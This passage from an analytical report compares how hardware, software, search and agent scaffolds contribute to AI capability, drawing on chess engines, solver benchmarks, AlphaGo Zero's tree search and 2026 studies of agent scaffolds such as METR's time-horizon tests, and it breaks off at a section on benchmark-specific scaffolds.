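A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Elo is a form of the log-odds measure from the previous section, since each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided chess engine progress among better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation needs its own category because developers write engines for the machines of their day. A technique might help only when the engine can search millions of positions per move, and waste time on a slow machine. Comparing engines only on modern computers would count all of that adaptation as better software.

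Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches:

- The old engine plays on an old computer. How little computing power does the new engine need to beat it? The answer measures how much better the new software is at the job the old engine was built for.
- The new engine plays on a new computer. How much computing power does the old engine need to beat it? The answer measures that same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger computers.

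In Christiano's example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's compute to reach the old level of play, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's compute to reach the new level. The new software therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100 at the old level and 10,000 at the new level. Adaptation accounts for the factor of 100 between these two figures.

Both matches need careful controls. In the match on the old computer, the engines should have only as much memory as that machine had, though Christiano was unsure how memory should grow with computing power. Christiano also wanted to remove stored opening moves and endgame solutions if producing them took more computing power than the old engine's developers had. Otherwise the experiment would count work that big computers did in advance as software progress. Even then, the match on the old computer could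 understate progress, because few people still try to write the best engine for a slow machine.

The same split applies to agents. A scaffold written for this year's models may rely on their ability to follow long instructions, and so do little for an older model. Measured progress in training AI models also depends on the starting point. According to *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of work at the research group MIT FutureTech, progress can look exponential against one baseline algorithm and be zero against another.

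### New engines on old computers

Before taking up Christiano's question, Hippke (2020) had tested a modern engine, Stockfish 8, in *Measuring hardware overhang* by limiting it to the number of positions that older computers could have searched. With the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC processor in 1997, it played at about 3,000 Elo. That year, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850. Hippke estimated that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994.

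Hippke uses the term "hardware overhang" for this kind of gap, in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough. When better software arrives, the capability can appear on machines that people already own. A better scaffold could likewise produce a new capability from a model that is already widely available.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the test with measured speeds for old processors. Its revised estimate was that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a PC in 1997. Real PC engines reached that level around 2006, about ten years after the hardware allowed it. The dates are rough. Hippke's benchmark for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, combined with the ratings in the same post, would give Stockfish a rating near 2,980 in that year. The tests also did not limit memory to what old computers had.

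The second version includes a series of ratings at ever lower computing power. Each row here has one-eighth of the computing power of the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 62 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 210 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 314 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 813 |

The same eightfold change in hardware speed made a difference of 62 Elo points at the top of the speed range and 813 at the bottom. The number of Elo points hardware contributed therefore depends on how fast the computers already were.

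### Old engines on new computers

The other half of Christiano's experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a descendant of one of the strongest engines of the early 1990s. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish.

A result like that cannot give a rating. Turning the Elo formula around, a score of s implies a lead of

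D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

and when s is 1, this has no finite value. If the games were independent, 1,000 straight wins suggest a lead of at least about 1,130 points, but they fit a lead of 1,500 or 3,000 equally well. The 149 problems that no old optimisation solver could finish pose the same difficulty. Slowing Stockfish down until the games were even would produce a number, but that would answer Christiano's question about the old computer, not the one about the new computer.

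Hippke therefore chose a smaller gap and compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster. With 8 times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

The share this represents depends on the rating list. The two versions are 379 points apart on CCRL, a list that compares many different engines, and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests. The 189 points are 50% of the first gap and 30% of the second, so Hippke concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms explain 50–70%.

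These shares probably overstate hardware's contribution. Stockfish's developers test versions against each other on equal terms, and Grace describes CCRL's conditions as equivalent hardware and time for every engine. If so, the whole gap between the two versions comes from software, and the gain from faster computers is additional. If the two gains add up, the total on the CCRL scale is 379 points from software plus 189 from hardware, or 568, and hardware contributed a third of it. Measuring in computing power gives a similar answer. Hardware's factor of 8 is three doublings and software's factor of 32 is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

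The 631-point gap also fits poorly with the other results. Three doublings gained Stockfish 3 only 189 points, so the last two would have to gain 442, although engines usually gain less from each further doubling. Matches between versions of one engine probably exaggerate the difference. Two versions of Stockfish evaluate positions in similar ways, so the new one finds most of what the old one finds and a little more, and it can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. The same improvement may gain less against an unrelated engine, which has different weaknesses. Developers also tend to keep changes that beat the previous version, which favours changes that work against that opponent. Hippke's ratings for Stockfish 8 at lower speeds come from matches against slower copies of itself, so they may overstate how much it lost.

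Hippke played these games at 30 seconds or less, and longer games could give a different split between hardware and software. The two halves of the experiment also used different engines, so the results can't separate adaptation from general improvement. The results still suggest that software contributed more than hardware to Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2021.

### Why other studies credit computing power

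Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Using decades of results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, they found that computing power explained from 49% (in Go) to 94% of the variation in performance. In chess it explained 88%, which left 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

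The studies differ because they measure different things. Hippke ran the same engine with different amounts of computing power. Thompson and colleagues compared 31 historical chess programs, each with its own software and computer. They fitted a straight line to the programs' ratings and the logarithm of their computing power, and the 88% measures how closely the programs follow that line.

But software and computers improved over the same decades. Suppose better computers and better software had each added 20 Elo points every year. Ratings would have risen in step with computing power, which would have explained 100% of the variation while causing only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, which credits computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". In Christiano's terms, their method attributes adaptation to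 computing power, along with any other software progress that happened at the same time.

They argue that the link is causal because engineers in these fields have shown in experiments that more computing power improves results, and because organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it does not show how much of the historical gain came from it.

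The slope of the line has the same problem. Ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points, so an eightfold increase would be worth about 219. Stockfish 3 gained close to that, 189 points, but Stockfish 8 lost only 62 points from an eightfold cut at the top of its range. A forecaster who used the slope to predict how much Stockfish 8 would gain from a faster computer would have greatly overestimated the gain.

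Grace had found a similar error in older research on chess. Two writers had noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra move they could look ahead, and attributed this to faster hardware. Grace pointed out that this would be right only if software had made almost no progress in those years.

Thompson and colleagues show that steady progress can require large increases in computing power. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were only about a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate. Progress continued because computing power grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. If that growth slows, progress in fields that depend on it will slow too, unless their software improves faster.

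### Results from other fields

Grace's survey covers logic solvers, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware in these areas, or between a third and a half of the total progress. Hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess and Go, though the estimates were noisy. The record for the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but people also spent far more computing time on each attempt, and Grace could not separate the causes of the growth.

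One of Grace's examples shows how easily hardware and software gains can be confused. In 2008 the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped. The organisers had moved some programs to a faster computer, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had joined the list at about the same time. Other lists, which had kept their hardware, also showed a large jump. Comparing the lists suggests that the new computer added about 120 points and the new program added the rest, a split that could not have been worked out from the Swedish list alone.

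Grace also found faster progress on harder problems, in line with the CPLEX studies. Solving times fell by 9% a year for SAT competition problems that had first taken less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Chance may account for some of this difference, because a problem that took unusually long in the first competition through bad luck would tend to be solved faster in the next one even with no progress.

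### How the choice of problems affects the results

Hard problems gain more, so the choice of test problems affects the measured speed-up. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too quick to time reliably, and they note that a stricter rule would have raised the speed-up. Bixby removed 559 problems as too easy when he cut a library of 2,791 down to his test set of 1,852.

Examples chosen afterwards can be misleading. Grace reports times for SAT problems that a researcher had selected to illustrate fast progress. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, but solvers in the regular competitions improved by only 5–15% a year. Grace's physics figures come from a report that argued for more spending on simulations, so they probably lean towards success stories too. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because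 two had too few data points and the third's data looked unreliable.

Developers also tune their programs to well-known tests. Koch and colleagues say that years of tuning on MIPLIB problems may have inflated the measured progress of new solvers. But a comparison will also miss some progress, because people rarely build models that current solvers cannot handle, and test collections therefore contain few of the problems that only a future solver will make practical.

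Biere and colleagues had reason to worry about both selection and tuning, because they had competed in or organised the SAT competitions themselves, and competitors develop their solvers on problems from earlier years. To check, they tested solvers on problem sets from six years between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers did better on all six sets, with only small changes in the solvers' ranking, so tuning is unlikely to explain the long-term trend.

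The choice of test problems can decide a comparison even between two recent solvers. In 2023, competitors submitted many problems that suited the techniques in their own solvers. The winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of that year's 400 problems, while the previous year's winner solved 232. On the 2022 problems, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272 and the older solver solved 281. One year of work on software therefore appears as a gain of 53 solved problems on the 2023 set but a loss of nine on the 2022 set.

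## In game engines built on a neural network, how much strength comes from the search around it?

The comparisons of solvers and older chess engines separate software from hardware, but they are little help in separating models from scaffolds, because most of those programs contained no trained network. Many newer game engines have a network that can choose moves alone or inside a search program that calls it many times, so researchers can measure how much the search adds. In published tests, it added from under 300 to more than 2,100 Elo points, depending heavily on how much searching the engine was allowed to do.

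### How a search program uses a network

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, is the standard example. Given a position, its network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the search program uses these outputs. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each with three steps:

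1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows one move after another through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Expand and evaluate: it runs the network on that position and stores the move probabilities and the estimate.
3. Back up: it goes back along the path and updates the average estimate for each move on it.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

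In the first step, the program chooses the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a), where

U(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimate so far for the positions that follow the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c sets how widely the program explores. Suppose two moves are legal, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The program has tried the first 12 times, with an average estimate of 0.1, and the second four times, with an average of 0.2. If c is 1.5, their scores are 0.42 and 0.56, so the program tries the second move next.

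The search can overrule the network's first choice. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that ranks a pawn-winning move first. Further simulations turn up a dangerous reply, the move's average evaluation falls, and the program runs more of its simulations on a safer move. The network's weights stay the same throughout. The network corresponds to an agent's model, the search program to its scaffold, and the number of simulations to its inference budget.

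### Taking the search away

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament of Go programs with five seconds per move, and it earned an Elo rating of 5,185. They also entered its network without search, playing the move it considered most probable, and it earned 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. It was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), which used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

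Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, report similar tests in chess. They tested the networks of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method. The ratings come from a single tournament, so they form a rough two-by-two comparison:

| Elo rating | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
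|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's network and 566 to Leela's, an interaction of −127 points. Search accounts for 52% of the 1,081-point gap between the weakest and strongest players if it is added after switching to Leela's network, and 64% if it is added before. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size, so 400 simulations take a different amount of compute on each.

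Part of the gain requires very little search. A program can also run the network on each position it could reach in one move, about 30 on average, and choose the move that leads to the best one. With this method, AlphaZero's network reached a rating of 1,992 and Leela's reached 2,418. With these ratings as the baseline, the interaction between network and search is only −38.

Braun tested a single small chess network at several budgets:

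| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. At the two largest budgets, the program ran several simulations at once, each without the others' results, which may have weakened its play. Even so, the gains clearly shrink, to about 57 points per doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) found a similar rate with another small chess network. The first 800 simulations added 286 points, and each doubling from 800 to 12,800 added about 55 points.

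These figures can overstate or understate how much search contributes. The network's rating when it plays without search still reflects a benefit from search, because AlphaGo Zero's training adjusted the network to match the moves search selected. Without search during training, the network would probably have been much weaker.

A network trained to work inside a search may play worse alone than it could have with different training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that such a network learns from games played with search, then faces different positions when it plays without search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero with a modified version called VISA-VIS in a game small enough to check every position. Both played perfectly with search, but VISA-VIS's network was much stronger without it. Removing the search would therefore have given different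 estimates of how much it contributed to two equally strong programs.

### Keeping the search and changing the network

The reverse experiment keeps the search and replaces the network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and ran each in AlphaGo Zero's search. A newer network design added over 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks of earlier versions, one for choosing moves and one for estimating who would win, added about 600 more. Part of this second gain came from speed, because the combined network needs less computation and the program can run more simulations in the five seconds allowed per move.

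The chess engine Stockfish made a similar change in August 2020. It uses alpha-beta search, which looks several moves ahead and skips any continuation that cannot affect its choice. A formula written by experts used to score the positions that the search reached. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the small neural network that took over this job. The engine has to recalculate only part of the network after a typical move, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

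The new version, with the neural network, gained 92.8 Elo points over the old one in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread. It gained 89.5 in 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, so the network's benefit was almost the same with up to sixteen times the computation. Later releases are harder to interpret. The Stockfish 12 announcement credits the gain in strength both to the network and to "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

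*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design gained Leela over 100 points, and notes that major engine releases rarely gain more than 50. The gains from better evaluators in Stockfish and Leela are much smaller than the loss from removing search. That does not make search more important, because the new evaluators replaced ones that were already good, while the other tests removed search altogether. With an untrained network, AlphaGo Zero played at random even though it was searching.

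### Can more training replace search?

*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) suggests that better training cannot easily replace search, because AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without it. But that comparison used only one trained network, so it cannot show whether more training would have narrowed the gap.

Ruoss and colleagues tried to train a network to play chess without search. They used Stockfish 16 to score about 15 billion moves from human games, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level.

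Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated only 2,299. Suggested reasons include differences between the human and program player pools, and occasional tactical mistakes that programs punish more reliably than humans do. In the paper's own tournament the network was also rated 2,299, while Stockfish reached 2,711 at the settings used to produce the training data. Training had replaced much of the search but not all of it. The size of the gap also depends on the test. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), but was 171 points weaker than AlphaZero in games.

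Even this player had a small scaffold. It sometimes failed to finish off won games because it rated many moves as equally good. When the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program ran Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's top move.

Jones (2021) measured how well training and search substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents with different amounts of compute and tested them with different amounts of search. Agents trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. Ten times as much search raised playing strength about as much as seven times as much training compute.

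Search takes little compute in absolute terms because, as Jones explains, it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But the engine has to search again at every move, and it is trained only once. Training an agent with ten times the compute adds nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for all later search. The larger training run therefore lowers total compute once the original agent would have spent more than about 9.6 times its training compute on search. For an agent that will play only a few games, more search reaches the same strength with less total compute.

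Jones cautions that the exchange rate may be special to Hex, and the chess results support this. In Hex, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so at Jones's rate ten times the search should add about 425. Braun's chess network gained 469 points from a tenfold increase in search at low budgets but only 137 at the highest ones. A constant exchange rate would therefore fit that engine poorly, unless the gains from training shrink at the same pace.

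Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) applies such results to language models. It estimates that ten times more computation per task is often worth between half and one order of magnitude of pre-training. Jones's rate of about 0.85 falls in that range. But the essay warns that many methods reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and that getting past it takes new research.

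### Better search on the same budget

Removing the search, or giving it more simulations, also changes the inference budget. Game researchers have much less often compared search programs on equal budgets. Alsakka ran the same network in two kinds of search. Alpha-beta search levelled off at a rating of about 2,550, while the tree search described above reached 2,749 with 800 simulations. The ratings were uncertain by about 100 points, but they suggest that a better search procedure can add substantial strength by itself.

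Another of Alsakka's experiments shows that ratings can be misleading. A new version of the tree search, which considered many moves briefly and then concentrated on a few, appeared to be as strong as the standard one and 4.8 times faster, but the ratings had a margin of error of 89 points. When Alsakka played the two versions against each other in thousands of games, the new one was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations. With equal time, there was no clear difference.

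### Does the record of engines and solvers apply to AI agents?

Some of the strength comes from the search. AlphaGo Zero shows that a network with fixed weights can be far more capable inside the right program than it appears alone. An evaluator who tested only the network would have placed it slightly below a program from two years earlier. The gain also varies with the search budget, so an estimate of how much a scaffold adds means little unless it states the budget. Both points hold for language models too, though the size of the effect may be very different.

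The most important difference is that games have exact rules. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things they gave AlphaGo Zero. The search uses the rules to work out the position after any series of moves, and to determine the winner when a simulated game ends. A language-model agent usually has to send a command to a server to find out how the server will respond, and it cannot take back an email. The analogy is closest for programming, where an agent can try a change on a copy of the code, run the tests and start again. Forethought likewise expects extra computation to help most on tasks whose answers can be checked objectively. For tasks without such a check, the gains from search in games are poor evidence of what a scaffold could add.

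A second difference may make the games understate the effect. Tree search gives the network more computation but no new facts, since everything relevant is already on the board. An agent's scaffold can supply new information from a web page, a database or the output of a program. That can make a task easy that the model could not otherwise do in any number of attempts. But a scaffold combines many such parts, so unlike tree search, it has no single setting to turn up.

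Engine developers can also measure progress much more precisely. Stockfish's 60,000 test games gave a margin of error of about two Elo points. A benchmark of 500 independent tasks has a margin of about 4.4 percentage points when an agent solves half of them, equivalent to about 30 Elo points. Because engine developers have one clear goal and precise tests, they can find and keep very small improvements. Stockfish gained about 80 points a year over the five years to version 14. Scaffold developers cannot count on the same steady progress, because they work on many kinds of task and could easily mistake noise for a gain, as Alsakka did at first.

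One reader of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that chess is a biased choice, because a field with a long and consistent record probably advanced through a "slow accumulation of little tricks" without a sudden breakthrough. Another argued that neural networks had changed the field so much that we can learn little about AI from older engines. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances by small tricks, and that if doubling research effort has similar returns in several fields, this is some evidence about the returns in the next one.

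Christiano's reply is reasonable as an answer about how quickly software improves as people put more work into it, but it is less helpful for scaffolds. The solver and engine records combine improvements to every part of the software, so the overall trend could continue while the contribution of search rose or fell. AlphaGo Zero used a simpler search than earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had estimated who was winning partly by playing simulated games to the end. Its better network made this unnecessary. Parts of an agent's scaffold could become unnecessary in the same way as models improve, but only tests that run old and new scaffolds with the same language models can show how often this happens.

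Scaffold gains can also move into the model. Forethought describes AlphaGo Zero's training as a cycle in which search makes the network stronger and training then teaches the network to play more like that stronger version. A developer could similarly train a language model on an agent's successful work in a good scaffold. The next model would perform better even without that scaffold, so a forecaster who added the scaffold's old gain to the new model's score would count part of that gain twice.

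## How much does changing the scaffold change what a current model can do?

In 2026 studies that kept the model fixed, changing the scaffold moved scores by between about one percentage point and more than 50. The gaps were largest when one scaffold suited the task or the model poorly. Between good general-purpose scaffolds, the gap was usually around 10 points or less, and in several tests developers' own scaffolds did no better than simple ones.

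### Studies that found large differences

GAIA is a set of questions that may require a general assistant to search the web, read files and combine several facts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered predictions and then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the second, the model plans the work, does it and reviews it, taking a separate role for each step. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then tells it to carry out the plan.

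These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions:

| Model | Gap in points, all runs | Gap without runs hit by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two scaffolds with a planning step. Anthropic's web tool returned an error code that the test software could not read, and the run stopped. Opus shows a gap of 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Counting them lowers the scaffolds' scores because of an unrelated fault. Leaving them out may make the scores too high, because the lost runs involved fetching web pages and those questions may have been harder than average.

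Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, the Claude models fit this prediction on the 53 easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of any model, and Starace rejected the prediction. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had the smallest gap, so the result does not show that stronger models generally depend more on scaffolds.

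Unlike the other two scaffolds, the ReAct scaffold also had no text editor and had a web browser instead of a search tool. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the gap is still due to the scaffold, but planning and reviewing may not explain all of it. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the same planning.

Scaffolds can change the cost of a task even more than the success rate. Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agents' accuracy and cost. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one written for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the benchmark-specific scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so such a switch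 reduces cost by roughly as much as two years of progress.

In the same analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. They first predicted each agent's log-odds of success from its cost and the benchmark, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the model did. This method may favour scaffolds because most of HAL's specialist scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, so the calculation can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks.

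*How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on 350 real software problems. Scores differed by up to 29.4 points among nine models in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, and by up to 27.4 points among five scaffolds running the same model, Qwen 3.6-flash.

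The second figure is for Qwen, the more sensitive of the two models to the choice of scaffold. With GLM 5.1, the same five scaffolds differed by only 12.5 points. A revised version of the study tested seven scaffolds with three models, running each pair three times, and again found the largest gap with Qwen, at 24.3 points.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, show that scaffolds can still matter a great deal for the strongest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the real difference could be larger than the measured 29.7 points, and the test can no longer rank the best scaffolds.

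### Studies that found little difference

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, has repeatedly checked whether developers' scaffolds outperform its simpler ones. Its main measure is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. METR finds out how long each test task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's results:

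P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that an expert completes in time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a four-hour time horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take experts four hours, and a larger share of shorter ones.

In February 2026 METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's scaffold for reasoning models. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for advice, then makes several calls to propose actions and more calls to rate the proposals.

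METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. This shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the test. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

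METR repeated the Claude Code run with 32 million tokens per task, up from 8 million, because Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct. The time horizon barely changed. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

These results make a very large advantage unlikely, but they do not show that the scaffolds are equal. METR thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better in Codex than the ordinary version, though probably not enough to more than double the time horizon. It also suspected that extra instructions not to give up early would help both Claude Code and Codex somewhat. Both products usually work with a person who checks on progress, and some failures reflected this. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

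*SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on the software that runs AI models for users, found a similar result for newer models. Its standard scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is deliberately simple and works with any model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each completed 75.5% of the tasks with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code. These percentages correspond to averages of 40, 39 and 37 of the 53 tasks, so the differences could easily be chance. Arjmandi's test of 80 coding tasks also found little difference, with developers' scaffolds and a neutral one scoring within about a point of each other.

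Scaffolds mattered even less in a study of scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then used those measurements to predict its success as an agent. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

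That study compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a similar loop with a more structured format for using tools. Its models differed much more, ranging from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The 1.5% therefore shows that choosing between two similar loops made little difference, but we can't infer from it what a very different scaffold could do.

### Scaffold choice compared with model choice

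Comparing models of similar ability can also make the scaffold look more important relative to the model. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model, ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They deliberately chose models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard, and their argument covers only models of comparable ability. The scaffolds ranged from a bare loop to one with retries, self-checking and the ability to return to an earlier state. They report that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models. Variance squares the differences, so the typical difference between scaffolds was about 2.8 times that between models.

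The widest comparison is *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, data and software tasks. Each task's score gives partial credit for the parts completed.

| Study | Points between best and worst scaffold, same model | Points between best and worst model, same scaffold | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 | Three with similar coding scores |
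| Zheng and colleagues, first version | 12.5 and 27.4 | 29.4 | Two for the scaffold gap, nine for the model gap |
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 10.9 to 14.8 in five scaffolds, 32.9 and 45.6 in the others | Ten, from small local models to GPT-5.6 Sol |

In the Harness-Bench results, someone already using one of the five better scaffolds had more to gain from changing the model than the scaffold. But a user choosing among three equally strong models is in the position Zhang and colleagues describe, and should pay more attention to the scaffold.

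### Weak scaffolds and large gaps

Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline scaffold in each comparison, which can be very weak. Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw to their coding test with a minimal adapter that asked the model to write its code changes as text in a strict format. Small mistakes in line numbers or spacing made many answers unusable, and GLM 5.1 solved only 19.1% of the problems. The same model solved 73.4% with a better adapter, which let it edit the files directly and used ordinary software to record the changes.

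HAL's general-purpose scaffold is a weak baseline for coding. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems in SWE-agent, a scaffold written for coding, and 34% in the general-purpose one. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline, and that many of the other scaffolds would have looked very impressive against a baseline without tools.

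Different baseline scaffolds may also explain why two results for Claude Opus 4.5 seem to conflict. On a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the model scored 45.9% in the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no such advantage when it compared Claude Code with ReAct. METR's preliminary results suggested that ReAct suited Opus 4.5 better than Triframe did, so METR was comparing Claude Code with what appeared to be the better of its own two scaffolds. The two comparisons also used different tasks, and the leaderboard did not control for the effort that went into each entry.

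In Harness-Bench, six of the ten models scored lowest with the Nanobot scaffold. Leaving Nanobot out reduces the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for the three GPT-5.6 models from 5.0–6.6 points to 2.6–3.3. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once per task. If each average score had a random error of one point, the best and worst of six equally good scaffolds would differ by about 2.5 points on average.

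The large gaps matter because an evaluator who unknowingly uses a weak scaffold will badly underestimate a model. They are much weaker evidence of how much someone with a good scaffold could still gain from a better one. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, switching from the bare loop to the most elaborate scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points. Switching to that scaffold from the middle one, which already had retries and better handling of long records, added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

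### Scaffolds fitted to one benchmark

A scaffold written for one benchmark can score well on it by including instructions or tools that don't help with other tasks. Gundlach and colleagues warn that HAL's specialist scaffolds may have this problem, although many of them have fairly general designs.

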